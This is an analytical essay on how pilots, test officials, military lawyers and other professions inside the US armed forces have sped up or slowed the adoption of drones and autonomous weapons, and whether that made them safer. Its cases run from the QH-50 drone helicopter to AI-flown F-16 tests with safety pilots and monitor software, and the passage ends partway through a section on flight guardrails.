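# How Pilots, Officers and Testers Inside Militaries Have Shaped the Safety of Autonomous Systems

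## Which military professions decide how autonomous systems are used

Armed forces have used uncrewed machines for more than a century. Navies fired torpedoes before the First World War, American forces sent remotely controlled aircraft against Japanese positions in the Second World War, and the United States has flown large remotely piloted aircraft, or drones, in most of its wars since the 1990s. Engineers build these machines and politicians fund them, but pilots, missile crews, test officials and military lawyers influence which systems a force adopts, who operates them, how thoroughly they are tested and what a human must still decide.

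Whether that influence has made the systems safer is disputed. Most of the evidence is American, because the United States has flown large drones longer and in greater numbers than almost any other country, and much of its accident data and testing law is public. Other armed forces may well differ.

### Why professions defend their work

A profession is an occupation with its own training, credentials and career path, whose members claim the right to decide who does certain work and to what standard. In *The System of Professions* (1988), Andrew Abbott treated professions as rivals in a single system, whereas most earlier sociologists had studied them one at a time. He drew on the history of law, medicine and other fields in England, France and America. His central term is jurisdiction, the link between a profession and its work.

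Every profession wants full, legally backed control of some core area of work, but few get all they want. *Army Professional Expertise and Jurisdictions* (Lacquement 2003) applies Abbott's theory of professions to the US Army and describes the arrangements that give a profession less than full control. Two professions can divide the work, or one can control the ideas while others do the practical part. A profession can also advise another or work under its direction. The same range appears with drones. Pilots who insist that only pilots may fly them are claiming full control, while a lawyer who advises a commander on a strike has an advisory role.

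New technology upsets these arrangements. *The system of professions*, a review published three decades after Abbott's book of the same title, explains that when a technical change weakens a profession's hold on its work or opens a new niche, neighbouring professions move in. Many trades compete over work, but in Abbott's definition a profession can also use its abstract knowledge to claim a new kind of work as its own. Pilots do roughly this when they argue that flying a drone from a trailer takes airmanship. The review also notes that the theory can show where a dispute is likely but not who will win it.

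Pilots also have a personal stake in how autonomous systems are used. Blair and Helms, both Air Force officers who had flown drones as well as crewed aircraft, compared pilots with surgeons in *The Swarm, the Cloud, and the Importance of Getting There First* (2014). Both groups spend years acquiring manual skill and memorizing procedures, which computers and robots then make less valuable. Enterprising surgeons, they wrote, had found ways to use the robots to extend their own reach, and pilots could do the same.

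A profession that claims only its members can do a job safely has an interest in being believed, but its warnings may still be true. Its motives are weak evidence either way, so the warnings have to be judged mainly against accident records.

Unlike surgeons, soldiers have a single client, American society, and Lacquement writes that civilian leaders ultimately decide which work belongs to the Army. Officers can argue, advise and delay, but a defence secretary or Congress can overrule them.

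### What each service believes it is for

Abbott studies occupations, while Carl Builder's *The Masks of War* (1989) is about whole military services. Builder was an analyst at RAND, a research organisation with close ties to the US military. He argued that each service has a lasting personality that shapes what it buys and how it plans to fight. This is usually called service identity, meaning what an army, navy or air force believes it is for, and which people and machines it considers central to that purpose.

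Schneider (2023), in *Investing in Emerging Technologies*, summarises Builder's portraits of the three services. The Navy prizes tradition and independent command at sea. The Army centres on its people and their roots in the citizenry, and is slow to adopt new technology. The Air Force, the youngest of the three, sees itself as the embodiment of an idea about airpower, and its members are bound by what Builder calls "the love of flying machines and flight". Aircraft without pilots are awkward for the Air Force because they serve its idea of airpower but don't offer the flying its members love.

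Builder's portraits of the services are still fairly accurate. *Movement and Maneuver* (Zimmerman, Jackson and colleagues, 2019) revisited them thirty years later through interviews, documents and workshops, and found that the services' personalities endure but change slowly. It also concluded that the services remain the strongest organisations in American defence, although their lead over the defence secretary's office and the joint commands has narrowed since a 1986 reorganisation law. One of its examples of slow change is unmanned aviation, which the Air Force rejected on cultural grounds for years before deciding it was a boon.

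Schneider argues that specialties a new technology threatens to replace may resist it through budgets, doctrine and personnel decisions, and that a specialty has the most effect when it dominates its service without a rival. But competition between services can lead a service to seek control of a technology it dislikes, to keep a rival from owning it. Theodore von Kármán, a rocket scientist close to the Air Force's founders, recalled that they called all types of missiles "pilotless aircraft" to keep the project from going to the Army.

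### The people involved

Seven groups come up again and again in the American record.

- Rated pilots are officers formally qualified to fly crewed military aircraft. They have supplied most of the Air Force's top leaders.
- Naval aviators are their counterparts in the Navy and Marine Corps. In the Navy they share influence with submariners and the officers who run surface ships.
- Air-defence crews operate missile batteries such as the Army's Patriot, and supervise the software that sorts friendly aircraft from hostile aircraft and missiles.
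- Ground controllers, formally joint terminal attack controllers, direct aircraft onto targets close to friendly troops. A pilot normally needs the controller's clearance before releasing a weapon.
- Test pilots fly new or modified aircraft to find their limits and faults. Helms was one of them: he had flown F-16 fighters and went on to test drones.
- Independent test officials judge a weapon from outside the programme that develops it. The most senior is the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation.
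- Military lawyers, or judge advocates, review weapons against the law of war and advise commanders on their use.

The seven groups do not all fit the word "profession" equally well. Many air-defence operators are enlisted soldiers, and Lacquement counts only commissioned officers as members of the Army profession. The test director heads an office that draws on several career fields. But each group controls, or shares control of, a step that a system must pass.

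### The gates

A gatekeeper is a person or body whose approval, funding, certification or cooperation a system needs before anyone uses it. An American weapon passes its gatekeepers in roughly the following order, though the order changes in wartime.

A weapon usually starts with a requirement, the formal statement of what a service needs, and one that no service has asked for seldom gets funding. For 22 years the services shared control of requirements with a joint process, in which a council of their vice chiefs validated them. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his deputy ordered that process ended on August 20, 2025, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in *Hegseth Cuts JCIDS in Move to Speed Weapons Development*. A November version of the order, the Office of the Secretary of War's *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* (2025),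 makes the services responsible for their own requirements and leaves the council to rank the military's most pressing problems each year. (The Pentagon's leadership has used the name "Department of War" since September 2025.) A new board can still alter or end a service's requirement, but only by exception. If Builder is right about service identity, it now has more room to shape requirements than it had for two decades.

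The services can also end a system through the budget. Schneider finds that they are more likely to cut emerging technologies in lean years. The Air Force nearly cut the GPS satellites several times, weighing them against bombs that pilots guided by laser. Congress and the White House can restore the money, and Schneider credits them with saving most of the ballistic and cruise missile technology now in the arsenal. Hegseth has recently been creating other ways to bypass the services. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reported his order for a direct-reporting manager of unmanned systems, and *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) described the effort to set up a new command that Hegseth had proposed two months earlier.

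Testing is the gate with the firmest legal footing. Operational testing means trials of a finished system by typical users in realistic conditions, as distinct from a developer's engineering tests. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, the largest weapons programmes may not go beyond a low initial rate of production until such testing is complete. The sequence runs like this:

1. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation approves the test plan, including its funding, in writing.
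2. Military users run the trials. The manufacturer's employees may not help conduct them, except in roles they would also have in combat, and computer modelling alone does not count.
3. The director reports whether the testing was adequate and whether the results confirm that the weapon is effective and suitable for combat.
4. The defence secretary and the congressional defence committees receive that report before the Pentagon takes its final decision on full production.

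Under the section, the Pentagon must have the director's report before it buys the weapon, but it may buy it even if the report is unfavourable. The department can also send a system into use early, in which case the director reports as soon as practicable. The rule covers major programmes, so a cheap drone can fall outside it. In Abbott's terms the director has an advisory settlement, though with an unusually strong legal guarantee of being heard. In DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the acting director describes the job as that of a senior adviser to the secretary. The office may have less capacity to advise, however, since GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) records a May 2025 order to drop functions that the law does not require and cut civilian staff.

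The military services also decide who is qualified to operate a system. Gary Rafnson, writing at the Air Force's staff college around 2010, asked why the Army used enlisted soldiers as drone pilots while the Air Force used officers, although both groups supported ground troops in Iraq and Afghanistan. Army operators complained of unequal treatment, and Air Force operators felt that the job was beneath them. At about that time, the Air Force created a separate career field for drone pilots. Air & Space Forces Magazine described their training as some initial flying, an instrument qualification, a fundamentals course, and then instruction on the aircraft itself. Drone pilots now had their own credential and career path, and a division of jurisdiction between professions tends to begin this way.

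Lawyers check that a new weapon is lawful before the military fields it. The Department of Defense policy *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) also requires senior officials to approve some designs for weapons with autonomous functions.

With advice from lawyers and operators, commanders in the field write rules of engagement that set when their forces may shoot and at what. These rules can change how a system is used without changing its code. For example, a commander may forbid an air-defence battery to fire in automatic mode, or keep drones out of airspace where crewed aircraft are flying.

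Operators can refuse to use an autonomous system without any paperwork. A ground controller who distrusts drones can ask for a crewed aircraft, and a crew that has had too many false alarms can switch an automated function off. These choices leave few records, so this check is the hardest to study. It may also be among the most important, because it is the only one left after every official has approved the system.

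### Remote control, automation and autonomy

Arguments about "drones" often run together three different things.

Under remote control, people operate a machine from a distance. The Predator, an American drone that first saw combat in 1995, has a crew on the ground who fly it and aim its weapons, often over a satellite link from another continent. Under automation, software performs a defined task, as when an aircraft's computer lands it with no one at the controls. The software follows a procedure whose goal people have set in advance.

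Under the US policy definition, a weapon is autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can choose its targets and attack them with no more input from a person. A Patriot battery in automatic mode meets that definition because it can fire on whatever its software has classified as a threat, while the crew watches and can step in.

A single drone may land itself and still leave every decision to shoot with its crew. Most accounts of pilots opposing drones concern remotely controlled aircraft, which a person still flies, and the dispute is over who that person should be, with what rank and training. Blair and Helms argue that the hardware had been ready for years and that the obstacle was the standing of drone crews within the Air Force. They quote Major Gene Bigham, a fighter pilot who in 1977 was already describing drones steered by satellite from the basement of the Pentagon. Evidence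 about how pilots received such aircraft is only loosely relevant to weapons that choose their own targets, for which evidence about air-defence crews is much more relevant.

### Speed, accidents and control

"Did the professions help?" has at least three answers, depending on what one measures.

Adoption speed is how long a force takes to put a working system into wide use. The accident rate is the number of serious accidents relative to the amount of use. For American military aircraft, the usual measure is Class A mishaps per 100,000 flight hours. Class A is the most serious category and covers accidents that cause death, permanent total disability, the loss of an aircraft or costs above a set threshold. A force that adopts a system slowly can look safer than it is, because it has fewer accidents when it uses the system less. Suppose a cautious service flies its drones for 20,000 hours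 and loses four, while an eager one flies 200,000 hours and loses twenty. The cautious service has lost fewer aircraft, but its loss rate is twice as high, at 20 per 100,000 hours compared with 10.

Human control is the ability of people to understand, direct, limit and stop a system's use of force. (US policy uses the term "human judgment" instead.) An aircraft's landing record doesn't measure it, because a crew that always lands safely can still bomb the wrong building. There is no official rate for human control, so researchers have to infer it from investigations, especially of fratricide (mistaken attacks on one's own or allied forces).

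Adding people does not always add control. Blair and Helms complained that as demand for drones grew rapidly, the Air Force resorted to closer supervision, and parts of the system came to treat the crew as a source of inputs that produced a certain number of surveillance hours. With more people watching, the person in charge of the aircraft had less command of it.

### Three views of the record

One view is that established professions delayed useful systems to protect their own standing, and that the delay did little to improve safety. The best evidence for this view would be a working system that a profession held back and that did not increase accidents after an outsider forced its adoption.

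The opposing view is that professional caution made the systems safer, through trained operators, rigorous testing and a willingness to say no. To support it, defenders need to show that accident or fratricide rates were lower where standards were stricter, on comparable aircraft and missions. Evidence that testers caught faults in time, or that the safety record worsened after a check was removed, would also help.

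Some sceptics argue that technology and money mattered more than anyone's resistance, and that drones spread when satellite links, sensors and war budgets made them worth having. If they are right, adoption should have followed those things closely in every service, whatever its pilots thought. But *The Hand Behind Unmanned*, by Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald, argues that beliefs, service identities and individual leaders played central roles, according to the Hoover Institution's summary.

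The three views are hard to tell apart in wartime, because war brings money and breaks down resistance at the same time. A sudden surge of drones after September 2001 therefore fits the first view about as well as the third. Comparisons between services are more useful. The Army and the Air Force flew similar missions in the same wars with differently qualified crews, so a gap between their accident rates would be some evidence about the effect of training, provided their aircraft and landing software were also similar.

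## The view that established professions delayed useful systems

People whose status depends on a skill tend to undervalue machines that make the skill less necessary. They usually see their reluctance as prudence rather than self-interest, and say that the machine is unreliable, lacks judgment or suits only minor jobs. Critics of the US military have long made this argument about pilots.

Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who had worked on autonomy policy in the Pentagon, argued in *How to Lose the Robotics Revolution* (2014) that the biggest threat to the American lead in unmanned systems came from "hidebound cultures" and bureaucracy inside the Defense Department, more than from commercial rivals or falling budgets. He drew on the psychological idea of identity-protective cognition, the tendency to ignore information that would put a person at odds with a group they depend on. Officers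 identify closely with their service and specialty, so Scharre thought it would be surprising if they welcomed a technology that undercut their skill, even one that worked better in combat.

Scharre conceded that the services had embraced robots for reconnaissance and bomb disposal, but they resisted them for air combat and for evacuating casualties. His theory therefore predicts resistance where a machine does the work by which a group defines itself. He tested it by comparing the Army's Gray Eagle with the Air Force's Predator, which are nearly the same aircraft. The two services differed in the rank of their crews and in how much they left to software. The Army automated take-off and landing and was preparing a ground station from which one operator could direct two aircraft. The Air Force had its pilots fly by joystick and showed little interest in having one person control several aircraft.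 But the Army insisted on sending its operators to the war zone, because it expects soldiers to deploy, and so needed roughly two more operators at home for each one abroad. The Air Force avoided this need by flying its Predators from the United States. Each service rejected an efficiency that conflicted with its identity, although the Army also feared that the Air Force would take over its drones if it also flew them from the United States.

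Resistance from an established profession can explain the slow adoption of bad systems as well as good ones. It is evidence of harmful delay only if the system worked at the time and someone suffered from not having it.

### Steam engineers and the *Wampanoag*

A writer for the U.S. Naval Institute, an independent association for naval professionals, sees the pattern in the Navy's move from sail to steam. On sailing ships, line officers, who commanded the ships, directed the men who handled the sails. Steam shifted propulsion below decks, to engineers whom the Navy classed as staff.

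At 16 knots, the steamship *Wampanoag* was the fastest ship in the world, and observers at her sea trials found her steady and easy to handle in bad weather. In 1869 a board under Rear Admiral Louis Goldsborough, which line officers controlled, nevertheless judged her and her class "scarcely more than naval trash" and expected her to roll in bad weather and handle poorly. In 1878 more than 300 line officers signed a letter to the Secretary of the Navy that blamed the quarrel between line and staff officers on the staff's discontent with their "inevitable secondary importance". When the Navy began its steel steam fleet in 1883, it was years behind its rivals.

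This case comes closer than any other naval case to proving obstruction. The ship existed, her trials contradicted the board's technical objections, and the letter shows that rank was at stake. The harm caused by the delay is less clear. The United States fought no other naval power between the Civil War and 1898, so the delay lost it no battle. The Navy had also been building steamers routinely since the 1850s, so the line officers were defending sails as main or backup power, and their own authority over the ship. The Naval Institute writer does not consider whether thin peacetime budgets would have held the fleet back anyway.

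### A drone helicopter for destroyers

Naval drones had critics inside the service well before the 1960s. *Innovation From the Sea* (Marzluff, 2016), a staff college thesis by a naval aviator, describes the TDR-1, a radio-controlled attack aircraft that the Navy used against Japanese positions in 1944. Of 50 flown in combat, 31 hit or damaged their targets. Technical faults brought down 15 and enemy fire 3, and no American airman died. The Navy disbanded the drone unit the day after its last mission. Although the drone worked well enough, few people still needed it by then, because the main fighting had moved far to the north and the Pacific commanders had learned of the weapon only when the war was nearly decided.

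The QH-50, also called DASH for Drone Anti-Submarine Helicopter, met a more pressing need. In the 1950s the Soviet submarine fleet was growing fast, and American destroyers were gaining sonar that could detect a submarine well beyond the reach of their weapons. Many of the destroyers were also too small to carry a full-size helicopter, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *DASH Goes to War*. The QH-50 was small enough to fit and could carry two homing torpedoes or a nuclear depth charge. In an attack, according to Gyrodyne Helicopter Historical Foundation's *The DASH Weapon System*, a controller on deck launched the aircraft and put it on a heading. A second controller, inside the ship, followed it on radar, steered it to the position of the sonar contact, and released the torpedoes. He then flew it back for the first controller to land.

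Those who blame aviators for the failure of the QH-50 drone have good evidence. The Naval Institute writer says that pilots, who cared about fast jets, wanted nothing to do with it, so ships' officers flew it as a side duty, often for a few months and with little training. In June 1966 Vice Admiral Paul Ramsey, who oversaw naval aviation in the Pentagon, told a Senate committee that the Navy should use crewed helicopters because "in robots, you can't build judgment". That December Defense Secretary Robert McNamara refused the Navy $31 million to repair the drone fleet. Crewed helicopters later took over the mission.

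*How The Navy Failed DASH*, a page by the manufacturer's historical foundation, goes further and argues that naval aviators feared replacement. The foundation exists to honour the aircraft and is not neutral, but the page reproduces a letter that Lieutenant Commander Ira Anderson sent to the Chief of Naval Operations in September 1970. According to the letter, controllers served about two years and then left the programme for good, and they had no simulator on which to practise emergencies. Surface officers operated the drone while aviators administered it, and it was last in line for aviation money. Anderson blamed no single person or command, but a system that no powerful group regarded as its own would tend to have these problems.

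Neglect doesn't explain most of the crashes, though. By June 1970 the Navy had lost 411 of its 746 drones, or 55%. According to a breakdown that the foundation attributes to GAO, Congress's audit office, electronic failures aboard the ship or the aircraft caused 80% of the losses. Controller error caused 10%, enemy fire over Vietnam 5%, and engine or airframe failure 5%. The controller received no signal showing how the drone was actually flying, and the drone's small size made it hard to follow on radar. The electronics had no backup, so one failed part could bring the drone down.

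Marzluff traces these faults largely to the enthusiasm of Admiral Arleigh Burke, a destroyer officer who was Chief of Naval Operations from 1955 to 1961. Burke wanted the drone ready in time for a rebuilding of the destroyer fleet. The programme cut development from seven years to three and relied on a control system from a 1940s target drone. Marzluff draws here on GAO's *Adverse Effects Of Producing Drone Anti-Submarine Helicopters Before Completion Of Development* (1970), which advised against developing and producing a weapon at the same time. The Navy then investigated every crash as an aviation mishap. This procedure suited crewed aircraft but probably made the drone less safe, because destroyer captains responded by flying it less, their crews lost practice, and more drones crashed.

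The QH-50 also depended on a long-range sonar to find its targets. According to the online history *Gyrodyne DSN/QH-50 DASH*, the sonar took much longer to develop than planned and never reached many of the destroyers. GAO's *Adverse Effects of Producing the AN/SQS-26 Surface Ship Sonar System* criticised that project too, for putting equipment into production before testing was complete. Meanwhile the United States was spending heavily on the war in Vietnam, where there were no submarines to hunt.

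An admiral rushed the QH-50 drone into service while it was still unreliable, and the aviators did little to rescue it, but they did not block a working system. They might have saved it if they had tried, because some of its faults were fixable. To spot naval gunfire off Vietnam, the Navy fitted some QH-50s with cameras, a transponder for radar tracking and a link that sent flight data back to the controller. These drones scouted defended coasts without risking a crew.

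After the Navy lost aircraft in a 1983 strike on Syrian positions in Lebanon, Navy Secretary John Lehman pushed through the Pioneer, a small spotter drone based on an Israeli design. Under pressure from Lehman, an impatient civilian, the programme office got it flying from the battleship *Iowa* in four months instead of the planned two years. The Navy put naval aviators in command of the detachments, which gave the detachments the competence that the QH-50's crews had lacked. Marzluff credits the aviators' presence with better coordination in crowded airspace.

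### From strike drone to tanker

In 1999 the Navy began work on a stealthy drone that would fly from aircraft carriers. It merged the project with an Air Force one, and after the joint programme ended in 2006, the Navy had orders to build its own long-range carrier drone. According to Marzluff, it first tried to move nearly $2 billion of the money elsewhere, until Defense Secretary Robert Gates stepped in. The resulting test aircraft, the X-47B, made the first arrested landing by an unmanned aircraft on a carrier at sea in July 2013 and took on fuel in flight in April 2015. The Navy then ended the programme, after spending more than $1.4 billion.

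The aircraft that was supposed to follow kept changing. Marzluff sets out the successive requirements:

| Year | Programme | Main tasks | Expected airspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | N-UCAV | Reconnaissance | Protected |
| 2003 | J-UCAS (with the Air Force) | Reconnaissance, strike, jamming, attacks on air defences | Deep in enemy territory |
| 2006 | N-UCAS | Reconnaissance, strike, attacks on air defences | High threat |
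| 2011 | UCLASS | Reconnaissance, strike | Highly contested |
| 2013 | UCLASS, revised | Reconnaissance, counter-terrorism, light strike | Uncontested or lightly defended |

In February 2016 the Navy announced that the drone would mainly refuel other aircraft. It became the MQ-25 Stingray.

To critics, it looks as if pilots were protecting their most valued work, because they kept the strike mission and the drone that might have taken it over became a tanker for their aircraft. Marzluff cites a 2014 news report whose headline said the drone's requirements had shifted to preserve the Navy's next fighter. The House Armed Services Committee objected that the new drone would not meet the threat that had prompted the project. Marzluff concludes that the Navy itself has been the greatest obstacle to its use of drones.

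But no strike drone was ready to adopt. The X-47B showed that software could fly a jet on and off a carrier, but a combat aircraft would have needed years of further work on weapons and stealth. The changes also came from well outside naval aviation. In December 2012 the joint council of vice chiefs that then validated requirements cut the specification and made affordability its first priority, and a senior Pentagon official called the reduced strike role "born of fiscal realities". The tanker filled a gap, because the carriers' Super Hornet fighters were spending flights refuelling one another. If choosing it was a mistake, the harm would show in a war with a country like China, whose anti-ship missiles can reach more than 800 nautical miles and, in one case, more than 1,600. Those ranges would force carriers to operate far from their targets.

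More recent evidence suggests that an established order can delay a system even when nobody scorns it. For GAO's *Robotic Autonomous Systems* (2026), auditors interviewed more than 200 officials about the Navy's unmanned craft. Senior leaders had recognised for over a decade that the service needed to reorganise, but turnover among them repeatedly interrupted the work. Unmanned craft also competed for money with ships, submarines and carriers, and received little. The published findings, which date from March 2025, attribute the delay to structure and leadership and do not mention professional pride. The Navy has since put one executive in charge of buying these systems.

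### Drone crews in the Air Force

Robert Kinney and David Rayman, two officers writing in the Army War College's online journal War Room, note that Army, Navy and Marine pilots, but none from the Air Force, flew the Predator's first combat deployment, from Albania in 1995. When Navy officers later briefed senior Air Force pilots on the aircraft, the pilots laughed at it. But the Air Force's chief of staff, Ronald Fogleman, wanted the programme and got it, and by October 2001 Predators were firing missiles in Afghanistan. Between 2007 and 2015 the number of continuous drone patrols rose by 800%. It's hard to call that slow adoption, and the stronger complaint is about how the Air Force treated the people who flew the drones.

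The Air Force needed crews quickly and moved fighter and bomber pilots to the Predator against their will. Commanders often sent their least competitive officers, so the new community began with a poor reputation. Mike Byrnes, himself a drone pilot, surveyed 114 drone pilots and sensor operators (who work the cameras and guide the weapons) for *Dark Horizon* (2015). He reported that nearly 70% of drone pilots planned to leave. Overwork accounted for about a third of the causes he identified, and the rest were a culture that favoured traditional flying and the crews' sense that they could change nothing.

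Records support part of the grievance. Drone pilots' promotion rates were among the lowest in the Air Force from 2006 to 2013. One 2014 board gave places at residential staff schools to 7.5% of the drone pilots it considered, compared with 24.1% of the fighter pilots. Byrnes also reports that one squadron commander ranked officers with a spreadsheet that gave extra credit for fighter experience.

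Byrnes had no comparison group from other aircraft, and he offers innocent explanations himself. The career field was too young to have produced many commanders, and the first F-22 fighter commanders had also come from other aircraft. At one drone base, more than 570 junior officers competed for a handful of leadership posts. Even so, crews burned out, and in 2015 the Air Force cut its drone patrols from 65 to 60 to relieve them, which left ground commanders with less coverage.

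The Air Force was slow to let enlisted personnel fly drones, and its new career field for drone pilots was still open only to officers. In the defence authorisation act for 2017, Congress, seeing that other services used enlisted operators, ordered the Air Force to train enlisted pilots. According to Kinney and Rayman, the Air Force at first did so only on the Global Hawk, an unarmed reconnaissance aircraft that flies largely by computer and whose units already had more officer pilots than they needed. Only officers flew the armed drones, where the shortage was. Lieutenant General Robert Otto, a former intelligence chief of the service, doubted that the change would help, because the Air Force lacked instructors and more applicants would not produce any. If he was right, Congress had misread the shortage, though admitting enlisted pilots a decade earlier might have produced more instructors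 too.

The shortage also depended partly on which pilots the Air Force counted. Byrnes (2020), in *Synchronizing Change and Air Force Culture*, observed that when the Air Force said it was 1,200 fighter pilots short, it had just gained almost as many pilots for its attack drones. When a colonel suggested retraining drone crews as fighter pilots, a general refused, citing the constraints of a training system the general had just criticised. Byrnes also cited Air Force medical studies that found no appreciable cognitive difference between drone pilots and other pilots.

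Control of several aircraft by one person is a better example of delay. Early trials went badly because the displays were poor and the workload was too high, so the Air Force had good reason not to use the system as it stood, but it then left improvements unfunded. Gates, who openly complained about the service's priorities, directed nearly $50 million to the problem in 2010. Scharre wrote four years later that the Air Force had not complied. By then, the Army was about to field its two-aircraft station. The comparison is imperfect because the Army's Gray Eagle was more automated, but the level of automation was also a choice.

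Defenders of the Air Force reply that a slow drone suits wars against insurgents but would not survive against a modern air force. Byrnes calls this reasoning circular. He says the service declines to buy modifications that would address each objection to the Reaper, the Predator's larger successor, and then cites those objections as reasons to keep it out of major wars. He describes a virtual exercise in which Reaper crews forced the opposing side either to divert fighters, which left gaps elsewhere, or to let the drones attack freely. The exercise director threatened to remove them. This is the crews' account, and a simulation cannot show whether the aircraft would survive real missiles. The objection about survival is serious, but it also applies to some crewed aircraft. Byrnes wanted a separate major command where drones could develop away from such arguments, about a decade before Hegseth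 proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command.

In one of Byrnes's cases, professional pride may have made operations less safe. Drone crews were doing tactical calculations on office spreadsheets, so Captain Brandon Magnuson wrote a program that used the aircraft's data to show the pilot when to turn for an attack. Some leaders reasonably asked who would maintain the software after he moved on, and he found a contractor to do it. Others worried that the job would no longer be flying if software made the decisions too simple. At a lunch where another innovator had hoped to present a plan for more automation, a group commander remarked, "I don't need captains with good ideas". Byrnes says that such attitudes derailed the work. One of the tools left unused paired sensors to reduce civilian casualties, but he gives no test results for it, so the number of lives it might have saved is unknown.

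## The view that professional caution made systems safer

The Navy lost more than half of its QH-50 drones, largely because an admiral wanted them sooner than engineers could make them reliable. Defenders of the professions think such haste is more dangerous than delay. They argue that contractors earn their money on delivery and budget offices watch cost and schedule, while the people working near a machine can be hurt when its software behaves unexpectedly. These include pilots flying alongside it and ground controllers directing its fire a short distance from their own platoons. They have a strong motive to ask how a machine fails, and they know where to look because they have worked with bad radio links, fatigue and enemies who do not behave as the specification described.

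The argument's weak point is that operators who would be harmed if a system failed aren't always harmed by waiting to use it. A fighter pilot who keeps an unproven drone out of his formation is probably safer for it, but the infantry who get no air cover that night are not. Exposure to danger makes people careful about the risks they face themselves. Flight testing is the best place to look for evidence of whether that care uncovers real faults, because testers record what they find.

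### How test pilots work

An aircraft's flight envelope is the range of speeds, heights and loads within which it can fly safely. Test pilots begin well inside it and move outwards in small steps. Engineers predict what the aircraft will do at each step, then compare the recordings with the prediction. The team goes a little further on the next flight if the two agree, and otherwise stops until it knows why. When the system under test might lose control, a safety pilot is on board to switch it off and fly the aircraft home.

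This method is hard to apply to software that learns. A neural network learns its behaviour in training, so engineers have no list of rules to inspect, and good behaviour at one test point is weak evidence about the next. Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the Air Force historically kept machine learning out of flight-critical systems because of the risk and the lack of any independent control over it.

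*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) sets out the precautions for one such test, a formation flight of two aircraft with a neural network in control. Separate software monitors the network and overrides it if the aircraft get too close. If that fails, a human safety pilot takes over, and a buffer distance gives the pilot room to recover. The aircraft stay between a minimum and a maximum height, so they cannot hit terrain, and fly only in clear weather. These restrictions remove hazards that the test is not meant to study, but they also mean that a good result holds only in clear weather, at those heights, with a lead aircraft that turns at reasonable rates.

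### AI-flown F-16s

In 2019 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which sponsors high-risk research for the Pentagon, began its Air Combat Evolution programme to have AI fly dogfights, meaning close combat between fighters within sight of each other. In August 2020 the best of the competing AI agents beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator. The programme then moved the agents to a real aircraft instead of relying on the simulator result. It used the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 modified to imitate other aircraft, which the Air Force Test Pilot School flies in California.

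In December 2022 the agents flew a real fighter for the first time, against simulated opponents and with simulated weapons. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) quotes the programme manager, Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, as saying that the team had no major problems but saw some differences from the simulations. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), a partner in the tests, counted 12 flights between 1 and 16 December. The fighter, an X-62A, has a safety trip system that cuts off experimental software when the aircraft passes a set limit. AFRL reported that this system let engineers fly an agent, change it using the data and fly the new version within hours.

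Caution may sometimes save time, despite complaints that it only slows things down. Hefron estimated that using the X-62A saved the programme at least a year, because his team could skip a planned stage with smaller aircraft. The independent cut-off made it acceptable to fly software that nobody fully trusted.

The first dogfights against a crewed F-16 followed in 2023. The team started with defensive manoeuvres before letting the AI attack nose to nose, with the aircraft passing as close as 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour. Over 21 test flights, engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. The safety pilots could disengage the AI at any time but, Kohler writes, never had to during the dogfights.

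The 21 flights without an intervention are encouraging but limited evidence of safety. If each flight had a 13% chance of forcing the safety pilot to step in, a run like this would still happen about one time in twenty. The software also kept changing, so the flights did not all test the same system. A few dozen flights can expose common faults but are unlikely to reveal rare ones, which is why the method relies so heavily on limiting the damage when something goes wrong.

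The safety pilot could not have limited it at every moment either. If the two jets closed at 1,200 miles per hour, they covered 2,000 feet in a little over a second. Nobody can notice an error, judge it, switch off the software and steer clear in that time. At the closest point, safety must have come mostly from the distances the team had set and the easier manoeuvres it had flown first.

*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), whose contributors include an experimental test pilot for remotely piloted aircraft, noted that the X-62A had no real-world sensors and had not faced jamming, uncooperative opponents or any mission beyond air combat. Testers closed part of that gap in April 2026, when the AI used a live infrared sensor to make 27 intercepts of airborne targets in eight flights, according to The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts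 with IRST Pod* (2026). A parallel series tested rules that stop the software from breaching limits set by its users. The Air Force Test Center says its teams finished all the ground testing within three months. The target in the intercepts was a friendly T-38 trainer, though, and an enemy pilot would do much more to avoid interception.

Feedback from pilots also led directly to changes in the code. When Lockheed Martin flew missile-evasion software on the X-62A, students at the Test Pilot School told the engineers what was wrong with it, and The Aviationist (2026) reported that a corrected version was aboard within hours.

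The next step was to move from a one-off research jet to ordinary F-16s, under a programme called VENOM. The first flight came two years after the modifications began (D'Urso, 2026, *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification*). As is typical in flight testing, pilots first flew the modified jet themselves, in June 2026, to check that it still worked. AI control began a month later (Stassis, 2026, *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s*). The pilot in the cockpit monitors the AI and can retake control by flipping a switch. The kit doesn't change the F-16's core software, so if the new equipment develops a fault, the pilot should still have a familiar aircraft to fly.

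Mock dogfights have since become routine for AI, and Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* names combat beyond visual range as the next goal. Brigadier General James Valpiani, a former commandant of the Test Pilot School who ran the VENOM work, told DARPA (2026) that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI performs, and whether it can be trusted, in the confusion of war. In Abbott's terms, the test pilots extended their jurisdiction to AI.

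The test pilots' conduct is good evidence that careful testing finds faults and need not be slow, but weaker evidence about pilots in general. Test pilots make their living from new machines, whereas fighter pilots may have missions reassigned to them, so test pilots have less reason to mistake their own interests for safety concerns. Nobody has run a similar programme without test pilots for comparison. Test pilots also work alongside the developers and share in a programme's success, unlike the independent test officials who judge finished weapons.

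### Pilots who tried to break the limits

Testers can learn things from flights that they cannot learn from a designer's mathematics, as one set of X-62A flights shows in detail. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes software that keeps an aircraft inside set limits whether a person or an AI is flying. The team tested it with a human pilot at the controls in September 2024, over five flights and 14 test points.

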